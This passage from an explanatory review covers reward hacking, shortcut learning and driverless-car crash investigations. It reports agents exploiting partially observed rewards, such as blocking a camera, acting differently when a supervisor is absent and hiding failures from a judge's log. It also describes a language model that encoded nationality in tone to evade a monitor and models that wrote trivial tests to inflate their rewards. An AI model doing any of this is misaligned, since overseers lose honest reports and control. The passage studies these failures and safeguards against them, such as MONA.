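Here P(s,a|Φ(s)) is how often this state-action pair occurs among all pairs that share the same Φ(s), and Q̃ is the average value of the other pairs. The first factor shrinks as a pair becomes more common, so routine experiences get less weight than rare ones.

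Suau illustrates this with a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. Reaching the door earns 1 point with the key and nothing without it. Suppose the representation keeps only the agent's location. The table shows the weights for moving right towards the door from the adjacent cell.

| Chance of choosing the best action | Chance of having the key there | Q with key | Q without key | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
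|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

If Q weights each update, every success with the key makes moving right more likely, while a failed attempt without the key has a weight of 0 and changes nothing. Using the advantage as the weight instead makes moving right less likely after the failed attempt. Routine successes also soon have almost no effect, so they are less likely to erase what the agent learned about the key.

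Both weights lead to the same average update in theory, but the agent learns from limited batches of data, and a batch may contain no cases where the agent reaches the door without the key.

Suau tested PPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, in the same three worlds with ten seeds. PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the ordinary and the changed worlds, while those trained on Q did badly in the changed ones. REINFORCE gave similar results. In the T-Maze, the advantage-trained agent used the signal throughout the maze and kept taking different, equally short paths, while the Q-trained agent settled on one path for each signal.

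This seems to conflict with the earlier paper, where PPO failed even though it normally uses advantages. Suau hypothesizes that most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch, which removes the difference in weight between routine and rare experiences. In Key2Door, turning rescaling on made PPO fail the test again. Larger batches helped agents trained on Q in Key2Door and Diversion, but had little effect in the T-Maze.

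The argument assumes that the agent estimates Q at least partly from the returns it receives. If a network estimates Q from the same incomplete representation, the formula no longer holds as stated. Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments and says the advantage doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn the true causes. The advantage also can't supply missing experience. In the last row of the table, the agent reaches the door without the key on fewer than one visit in a thousand, so it rarely has a failure to learn from.

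### Evidence from simulated robots and racing drones

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested 160 agents on four simulated robots. They let one agent control a robot, then handed control to a separately trained agent partway through the run. They took the handover points from the first agent's best runs, so they knew a good policy could continue from there.

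PPO agents controlling a humanoid robot failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests but in 81.6% of tests where they took over from other PPO agents. For Soft Actor-Critic, an off-policy algorithm, the failure rate rose from 0.92% to 38.0%, so learning from older data did not solve the problem. A four-legged robot was much easier to take over, with average failure rates between about 2% and 10%.

Lan and colleagues observed that each humanoid agent kept its balance with its own fixed posture. Suau and colleagues regard this as a simple form of policy confounding, since an agent that always holds the same posture can come to rely on it. But Lan and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and the agents may simply have had no practice with other postures. The T-Maze experiments provide direct evidence that the agent used the signal and later ignored it, but the humanoid experiments provide no comparable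 evidence.

Lan and colleagues reduced the failures by starting some training runs from states in the agent's older runs. In most settings, this cut Soft Actor-Critic's failure rate after a handover to less than a third, without reducing ordinary performance. This method would help under either explanation, because it gives the agent more varied practice and keeps older situations in the training data.

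*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in drone racing. The drones receive the positions of the next two gates, so a policy could in principle use them to fly a new track. The researchers added a gate directly on the usual flight path of a policy trained on a single track. The drone flew through the new gate without having to change course, then lost stability and crashed. Another policy, trained on a track where the first turn was to the right, also turned right on a new track, which was the wrong way, and crashed.

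Green and colleagues conclude that such policies memorise a single trajectory, but they don't discuss policy confounding. A new track is also a larger change than a detour on a familiar one. The extra gate is closer to Suau and colleagues' tests because the drone could keep to its usual path, but the gate also changed what the drone observed.

To fix this, they trained one policy on many tracks at once and replaced each track when progress on it levelled off. This policy completed 69.8% of unseen tracks in simulation, while policies trained on a single track completed none. It was about 15% slower than single-track policies flying the tracks they had trained on. A version with memory scored 13% lower on a combined measure of success and speed.

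## What happens when reward depends only on what can be seen?

The agents in the previous section lost reward when a detour exposed what they had forgotten. But when the reward doesn't depend on hidden facts, an agent loses no reward by ignoring them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates this with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Its camera shows only part of the office, so its designers reward it for seeing no messes. The robot can then get full reward by blocking its camera instead of cleaning.

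Amodei and colleagues call this problem *partially observed goals*. They list it as one cause of *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the reward as written while defeating its purpose.

### Why closing its eyes pays

The argument has three premises. The goal concerns the state of the world, here whether the office is clean. The reward comes from observations. And it is easier to change the observation than to change the state.

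Suppose the office has five messes. The robot can clean one per step, and at the end of every step it loses a point for each mess in view. Over 20 steps, a robot that cleans loses 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 points, while a robot that closes its eyes immediately loses nothing. If the robot lost points for every mess, seen or unseen, it would still lose 10 points by cleaning but would lose 100 by closing its eyes.

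The three premises lead an agent to block its own view only if the reward also treats a missing view as a good result. A robot that earned points for seeing clean floor would gain nothing by blocking its view, though it might keep looking at one clean corner. The agent must also discover that blocking its view increases its reward, either by trying it or by planning with a model that includes it, and no other part of the reward can outweigh the gain.

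A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no messes can earn its reward by closing its eyes. Rewarding it for each mess it cleans removes that trick, but Amodei and colleagues note that the robot may then make new messes to clean. Capping the reward can make some extreme strategies less appealing, but it doesn't stop the robot from closing its eyes, because that earns only the ordinary reward for a clean office.

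### Could the reward use beliefs instead?

One reply is to reward the robot for what it should believe about the office, not for what it sees. If R(s,a) is the true reward in state s and b is the robot's belief, the reward for action a becomes

Σ_s b(s) R(s,a)

If the reward depends on what the robot believes, a robot that has seen five messes and then closes its eyes keeps losing five points a step, because it should still believe that there are five messes. As long as the belief is correct, the average of this reward equals the average true reward, so no policy can raise one without raising the other.

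Amodei and colleagues accept that there is always some reward function of actions and observations equivalent to the true objective, but they say it often involves complicated long-term dependencies and is "prohibitively hard to use in practice".

The reply also depends on the belief being correct. If the robot's software treats a dark image from a closed camera as a view of a clean room, the robot will become less confident that there is a mess, just as the simulated car in the first section became less confident that there was a hidden pedestrian. Unlike the car, a robot whose reward depends on its beliefs gains from the error, so training will tend to find any action that makes the belief too optimistic. The part of the system that maintains the belief therefore has to be trained for accuracy alone, and the agent must not be able to influence that training.

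### Who cannot see the harm?

It matters a good deal whether the agent, the reward function or a human judge is the one that can't see the harm.

| Who cannot see the harm | Example | What happens in training |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | A worn pump without a gauge | Failures still cost reward, so the agent can learn to take precautions |
| The reward function | A mess outside the camera's view | The harm costs nothing, even if the agent knows about it |
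| A human judge | A failed installation that is missing from the log | The reward depends on what the judge guesses |

Memory, inspections and a longer horizon can all help if only the agent's view is limited, because they help it earn more reward. But if the reward function has the blind spot, they may just make the agent better at exploiting it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) makes the general point that an agent has an incentive to overcome problems that reduce its reward, but a faulty reward gives it no incentive to correct the fault.

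### A supervisor who is sometimes away

Leike and colleagues built test worlds, each a grid of at most 10 × 10 squares. An agent usually earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. The agent observes this reward, but each world also has a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want.

In the Absent Supervisor world, the short path to the goal crosses a marked tile and a longer path goes around it. A supervisor is present in half the runs, and the agent can see whether one is present. Crossing the tile reduces the observed reward by 30 points only if the supervisor is present, but it always reduces the hidden score by 30 points.

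Another world, Tomato Watering, resembles the example of the robot that closes its eyes. The agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. On one square, the agent puts a bucket over its head, which makes all the plants look watered.

Leike and colleagues trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both learned to take the short path when the supervisor was away and to use the bucket instead of watering the plants. The researchers do not consider this a fault of the algorithms, which had no way to handle a wrong reward.

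"AI Safety Gridworlds" also considers the objection that such tests are unfair. Judging by the reward alone, an agent can't tell a bucket that only makes the plants look watered from a sprinkler that waters them all at once. The objection is sound, so the agent needs some other source of information. The paper discusses letting agents learn about the value of a state while they are in other states, for example from human judgements. An agent could then have evidence against using the bucket that the bucket cannot alter.

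### The same worlds with language models

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned these worlds into text and gave them to four language models from 2025. The prompts contained the grid, the agent's symbol and the available moves, but did not describe the goal or the rewards. The table shows the models' average scores without further training.

| Model | Absent Supervisor, observed | Absent Supervisor, hidden | Tomato Watering, observed | Tomato Watering, hidden |
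|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.81 | 0.41 | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 28.09 | 13.39 | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 22.49 | 5.39 | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 25.80 | 12.30 | 7.78 | 3.78 |

In Absent Supervisor, the models preferred the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, which explains the gaps more simply than Çağatan and Zhao's account of models gaming the reward without any training. Under the 2017 rules, an agent that always crosses the tile should have a gap of about 15 points, because the observed reward misses the 30-point penalty in half the runs, and the measured gaps are between 13.5 and 17.1. An agent trying to maximise its reward would have gone round the tile when the supervisor was present. These models could not have known about the penalty in advance, so they probably walked straight to the goal. The gap measures how much harm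 the reward missed, but it doesn't show that the models were exploiting the reward.

A test in a third world supports this reading to some extent. In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track, but it is rewarded only for moving onto arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can also collect reward by going back and forth over one arrow. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its goal was to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96, still well below the 48.42 of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which worked out the task from the grid. A good hidden score can also be accidental. In a world that tests whether agents avoid being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the square that shuts it down for an item to collect.

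Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all of them scored near the bottom in Absent Supervisor and showed no comparable gap between observed and hidden reward. After training, two of the three runs with the 7-billion model scored about 25 on observed reward and 10 on hidden reward. The 14-billion model scored about 40 and 25, though they stopped that run early to save money. Training raised the hidden score because the models learned to reach the goal, but it also created the gap.

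The 14-billion-parameter model's score of 40 is the clearest sign of exploitation. An agent that always crosses the tile can't average more than 35 if the supervisor is present half the time, so the model must usually have gone around the tile when the supervisor was present and crossed it when the supervisor was away.

The researchers tried giving credit to individual steps instead of whole runs, prompting the models to explore, providing a history of ten steps instead of two, and adding a bonus for varied output, but none of these changes closed the gap. They conclude that the models settle on a rewarding strategy before they discover the safe one. This may explain why the smaller models kept crossing in front of the supervisor, but it can't be the whole explanation. When the supervisor is away, the short path earns more reward than the long one, so an agent that had explored every path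 would still cross the tile.

### When a person judges from the log

Many AI systems, especially language models, learn their reward from people. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), human judges compare pairs of results, a program infers a reward from their choices, and the agent trains on that reward. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask in *When Your AIs Deceive You* what happens if the judges see only part of what the agent did.

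In their model, s is the whole sequence of states in a run, O(s) is what the judge sees of it, and G(s) is its true total reward. The judge has a belief B(s′|O(s)) about which sequences s′ could have produced that view, and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected reward under this belief. If the training method assumes that the judge saw everything, it will learn the judge's estimate in place of the true reward:

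G_obs(s) = Σ_{s′} B(s′|O(s)) G(s′)

For any policy, let J be the average true reward and J_obs the average of the judge's estimates. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the judge overrates its runs, and E⁻ the average amount by which the judge underrates them. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Training picks the policy with the highest J_obs. If that policy has a lower J than the optimal policy, it must have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. Lang and colleagues call a policy *deceptively inflating* if it leads the judge to overrate it more than the optimal policy does, and *overjustifying* if it gives up true reward so that the judge underrates it less. They prove that whenever RLHF of this kind picks a suboptimal policy, that policy is deceptively inflating, overjustifying or both. "Deceptive" here refers only to the judge's average error and doesn't require intent from the agent.

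In one of their examples, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The judge reads a log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, so that a failed installation leaves the same log as not trying. A failure that appears in the log is worth 5 points less than stopping after the driver, and a hidden failure is worth 5 + r points less, where r is the extra harm of not knowing about it.

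If r = 5, a hidden failure scores −10. A judge who thinks there is a 30% chance that a log with no mention of CUDA hides a failure will score that log −3. A log that shows the failure scores −5, so training favours hiding the error. If the judge's estimate rises to 70%, the log with no mention of CUDA scores −7, and training favours showing the error. But an agent that stops after installing the driver also leaves a log with no mention of CUDA, so it gets −7 too. Training therefore favours attempting the CUDA installation openly, even when it is likely to fail and stopping would be better.

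In a second example, the agent can install NumPy, another software package. By default, the installer logs only errors, so the judge can't tell a successful installation from no attempt. The best policy is to install NumPy with the default logging, but RLHF never picks it, because compared with doing nothing, it adds only the risk of a visible error. If the judge is optimistic enough that a silent log means success, the agent learns not to install NumPy at all. Otherwise, it learns to install it with a long report that the user doesn't want.

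Lang and colleagues consider two solutions. A judge who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about its effects would rate it correctly on average, even without looking at any log, but they call this case unrealistic. A more practical approach is to model what the judge believes and use that model to infer the true reward. In the NumPy example, this would recover the true reward, and small errors in the model would cause only small errors in the result. In the CUDA example, it might not. A success looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the judge's choices reveal only an average of the two rewards. The inferred reward for succeeding with errors suppressed could therefore be too high, and the agent would then learn to suppress them.

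Lang and colleagues derived their results mathematically and ran no experiments with people. They assumed unlimited comparisons, a judge who follows a standard model of noisy choice, and a log that depends only on the state. The results show what such training favours when a system can hide something, but they don't show how often real systems do so.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes giving less weight to a reward when human ratings vary or when several copies of the agent's value estimate disagree. The preprint reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in tests with simulated raters. The method assumes that ratings or value estimates will vary when the reward is wrong, but raters who all read the same clean log may agree completely and still be wrong.

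### Short horizons as a safeguard

An earlier section argued for a short planning horizon because an agent with little data may otherwise overfit. A short horizon can also help when the reward is wrong, because many reward hacks take more than one step, and the early steps are worth taking only for what they make possible later.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turn this into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the immediate reward plus all the later rewards, so an action that disables a camera can get credit for what the agent earns afterwards. MONA adjusts each action to increase only

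r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer gives this estimate without observing the action's consequences. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns only the steps that look useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all of them.

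In each of three test settings, the ordinary and MONA agents received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards affected the training of earlier actions.

The first setting was a programming task for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. The model wrote ten tests for a problem and then wrote code, and the reward for the code depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its code could easily pass. It earned a high reward, but its code did badly on separate tests that the researchers had withheld. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better code. Both results held over ten training runs.

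In the second setting, the model summarised a simulated loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and whether the applicant's income exceeded expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, even though the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same tight finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality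 had no effect.

The last setting was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earned 1 point, and the run ended when the camera saw a box go in. An agent could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. With an accurate approval score, an agent that optimised one step ahead pushed in a single box as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval score, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, agents with some horizons performed well without blocking the camera.

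### What MONA gives up

The approval must not depend on outcomes. In another version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the result became that summary's approval. The agent soon learned again to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries.

This restriction can keep an agent from learning good actions that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a MONA agent would have had trouble learning it. They prove that if the approval correctly reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. They don't recommend the method for current systems, where they consider better monitoring sufficient,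 but intend it for future systems whose plans people can no longer check.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that take a single step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Similarly, closing its eyes improves the robot's reward at once, so in the office with five messes, a robot that looks only one step ahead would do so immediately unless its overseer disapproved. And because MONA only removes an incentive, an agent may still take the first step of a longer hack for some other reason and then complete it.

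### Why one step is enough here and not for the pump

The pump controller without a gauge also optimised only the next step, and it ran every pump until the pump failed. Its reward was accurate, since it lost 100 points for each failure, but it had no incentive to service a pump because the benefit came later. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the reward was wrong, and the delayed benefit came from a hack. Optimising only the next step removes the incentive for both servicing and hacking, so the overseer's approval has to restore the incentive for useful actions whose benefits come later.

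An overseer's approval could lead the controller to service the pump at the right time. Suppose the overseer adds a fixed bonus of 10 whenever the controller services the pump. Servicing then scores 10 − 5 = 5 and running scores 10 − 20b, where b is the probability of wear. The controller therefore services the pump once b exceeds 0.25, which happens after four runs. This is the best schedule without inspections, and the controller follows it without looking past the next step. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that, for an agent that sees the state, optimising one step at a time is optimal if the approval equals the value of everything that would follow under the best policy.

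With a bonus of 5 or less, the controller still never services the pump, and with a bonus above 15, it services a new pump again and again and never runs it. To choose a good bonus, the overseer has to know how fast pumps wear, the hidden fact that caused the problem. An overseer who saw only the pump's output would have no reason to approve a service. The overseer could learn from past failures, but the more approval depends on the results of the agent's actions, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning.

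## What do driverless-car crashes show?

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations, which researchers built to isolate one fault at a time. A crash on a public road usually has several causes, but it also shows which assumptions engineers built into a working car. Two US agencies publish most of the evidence on these crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can act on safety defects. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them, as Lung and Carlson (2026) point out in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*

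### Tempe: one person, many objects

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. Software was driving the car at about 44 mph, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes the car's record of the last seconds before the crash.

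| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
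| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The car's sensors detected the pedestrian from about 107 metres away, so she was in view, but they could not directly observe where she was going. Software usually works this out by calculating an object's speed from its past positions. Uber's software discarded those positions whenever it changed its classification of the object. With only one position left, it could not calculate a speed, so it predicted that the object would stay where it was. As the woman walked steadily across the road, each reclassification made the software treat her as a new, stationary object slightly closer to the car's lane.

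The belief update in the first section starts from the old belief and adjusts it, but Uber's software in effect deleted its old belief about the pedestrian's movement each time it reclassified her. A system can keep the record that an object has been moving from left to right even when it is unsure whether the object is a bicycle or a car.

The software got her path wrong even at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, when the class had stayed the same long enough to provide some history to use. It gave each kind of object a typical goal, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. Unknown objects had no goal and counted as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

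Classifying her as a pedestrian might not have been enough either. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing elsewhere only from their observed movement, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It therefore used proximity to a crosswalk as a proxy for the intention to cross. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks.

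### The one-second pause

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to deal with real emergencies, but the software did not alert her when the pause began.

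After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact. In Tempe, the pause ended 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the earlier predictions mattered more than the pause. Within Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. It was about 48 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, so a correct prediction at that point would have let the car stop normally. When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres away, and braking at once within the same limits would have lowered the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

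Uber later changed all of these rules. The new software kept an object's history when its class changed, treated crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for pedestrians, and braked without a delay in emergencies. It also let braking force build up four times as fast. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and didn't hit the pedestrian. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash.

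### The operator and the company

The NTSB found that the operator's distraction was the probable cause. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards her phone, and was looking down from six seconds until one second before impact. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. The NTSB said Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak supervision of operators, also contributed to the crash, as did the woman's decision to cross there and Arizona's limited oversight.

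The software's rules still matter despite these findings, because the rules depended on the operator. A one-second pause is much easier to defend if somebody is watching the road, and the driving software could not observe whether the operator was. A camera recorded her glances, but Uber checked such videos infrequently. A few months earlier, Uber had also gone from two operators per car to one.

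Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system on, varying how the woman walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

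### San Francisco: pulling over with a person underneath

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds from impact | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
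|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk against the signal | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, in front of a Nissan | 15.0 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
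| 1.78 | It stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | 0 mph |

The car accelerated the whole time the pedestrian was in its lane, because a learned model correctly predicted that she would be gone before the car arrived. Koopman objects that California law requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when they approach someone in a crosswalk. The prediction also covered only the usual case, in which a person who has left the lane doesn't come back.

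About 4.8 seconds before impact, the paths that the software predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they would hit each other. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the software began to lose track of her. It finally braked for something in the road ahead, which it no longer identified as the person it had been tracking for over half a minute.

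Koopman writes that the car could have avoided her completely if it had reacted as soon as she entered its lane. Engineers hired by Cruise calculated that, to avoid her, the software would have had to send the braking command at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in the lane at that same moment, so the software had no time to detect her first. The engineers concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The stronger criticism is that the car should have been going slower before she landed in its lane. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the car would have needed only a little over half as much distance to stop from 13.5 mph as from 18.4 mph.

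The car pulled over for a different reason. Its software chose how to respond to a collision partly by where the car had been hit. The woman was so close that the car's body hid all of her from its lidar (laser) sensors except one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and the car pulled over. If the software had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have stayed where it was. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place.

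The software was mistaken about where she was. Uncertainty about whether she was a person did not affect this choice, because the software treated everything other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The car eventually stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software handled as a malfunction. Otherwise, it might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, since a car standing in traffic can cause another crash. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) gives the aim of pulling over as reducing "safety risks and other disruption". But suppose, with invented numbers, that driving on with a person underneath is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute. Pulling over would then be better only if the chance of a person being underneath were below 1 in 1,000. A car that has just hit something the size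 of a pedestrian and then lost track of it can't assume the chance is that low.

The car could also have gotten more information very easily at that moment, because it had already stopped. Remote staff were connected by video and audio within five seconds of the impact and could tell that the car had hit a pedestrian, but by then it had been moving again for about three seconds.

NHTSA lists the recall as covering 950 units of the software. Cruise said its update would have kept the car still in this crash. The recall dealt only with what happens after a collision, not with the car's acceleration towards a person in a crosswalk. NHTSA separately investigated how Cruise's cars drove around pedestrians, after two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

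Cruise made matters worse by not volunteering to regulators that the car had dragged the pedestrian. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and many of the company's leaders lost their jobs.

### Waymo and the school buses

A US school bus that is letting children on or off flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm. Other drivers can see these signals and have to stop, because a child they can't see may step out from in front of the bus.

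Waymo's driverless taxis have repeatedly driven past such buses. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January 2026, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 cases and Atlanta's schools nine. None of the Austin cases involved a collision. Waymo updated its software by 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December, but the violations in Austin continued.

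An incident on 12 January 2026 shows that asking for information doesn't always help. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

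A person's answer is one more observation that can be wrong. Suppose the software initially assigned a 90% probability to the signals being active, and assistants answer correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", that probability should fall to 32%, which is still far too high to justify driving past. The published findings don't include the probability the software assigned or the weight it gave the answer.

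In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query, which is not a finding of a defect, covers 2,895 vehicles. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after the date of the fix. This is good evidence that the update did not eliminate the problem, but weaker evidence that it achieved nothing, because the count depends on how many buses the cars met before and after the update.

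### A child between queued cars

In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, as described in the first section. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, five vehicles were queuing at a junction, and the child got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the vehicle in front. This crash is much closer to the van example than the Tempe and San Francisco crashes are, because the child was out of sight until she stepped out from between the vehicles.

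Waymo used its own model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at 14 mph. The estimate is for a driver "in this same situation", so it covers how quickly a driver reacts once the child appears, but not whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph past a line of cars outside a school. That choice of speed matters because a car at 12 mph needs only half the braking distance of one at 17 mph.

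Blad reports that NHTSA is examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave in school zones, especially when children are arriving or leaving, and whether they keep to the speed limit. The findings would help show whether the chance of a hidden child affected the car's speed. NTSB's investigations of this crash and of Waymo cars passing school buses in Austin were both still open in March 2026. CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* that the Austin investigation was expected to take 12 to 14 months.

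### Rules that people wrote

The Tempe and San Francisco crashes fit the definition of a shortcut fairly well. Three assumptions usually lead to smooth driving: that people cross at crosswalks, that someone who has left the lane is no longer a concern, and that a car should clear the road after a collision. Each failed when the outcome depended on a fact that the software had left out.

But the crashes are poor evidence about how training creates shortcuts. Engineers wrote the rules that deleted the woman's tracking history in Tempe, delayed the braking and made the Cruise car pull over. Learned components made some of the predictions, but neither investigation traced the crash to a learned habit such as the copycat problem. New training data alone would not remove a shortcut that engineers wrote by hand.

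The crashes also can't show that a car should stop whenever something is missing from its view. Lung and Carlson report that Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic in San Francisco in December 2025 because a power failure had put out the traffic lights. Planning for hidden pedestrians involves the same trade-off between caution and keeping traffic moving.

### From single crashes to crash rates

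Investigators look into cases where something went wrong, so their reports provide little evidence of how often driverless cars crash or whether human drivers do better. Calculating a crash rate requires counting all the crashes and all the miles driven.

Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first injury to a pedestrian in over five million miles. If such injuries happen independently, one in five million miles gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million. That range is too wide to show whether Cruise's cars injure pedestrians more or less often than human drivers do. The count also depends on definitions, since NHTSA had two reports of crashes involving pedestrians.

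The comparison for school buses is incomplete for a different reason. Waymo's chief safety officer said that its cars perform better around them than human drivers do, and CBS News quotes him as saying that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 violations a year. Waymo's cars committed about two dozen, but human drivers also encounter far more buses. The cameras on the buses, which recorded Waymo's violations, could count both groups' violations in the same way, but a fair comparison would also need the number of stopped buses that each group met in Austin. Waymo has said only that its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week across the country.

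Rare failures are the hardest to measure. Cruise estimated that its pull-over fault could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a repaired system has a rate below one in 10 million miles, a company would need to drive about 30 million miles without such a collision. For a rate below one in 100 million, it would need to drive about 300 million miles, or 60 times as far as Cruise had driven before the crash. The software would also have to stay the same throughout, because an update can change the collision rate.

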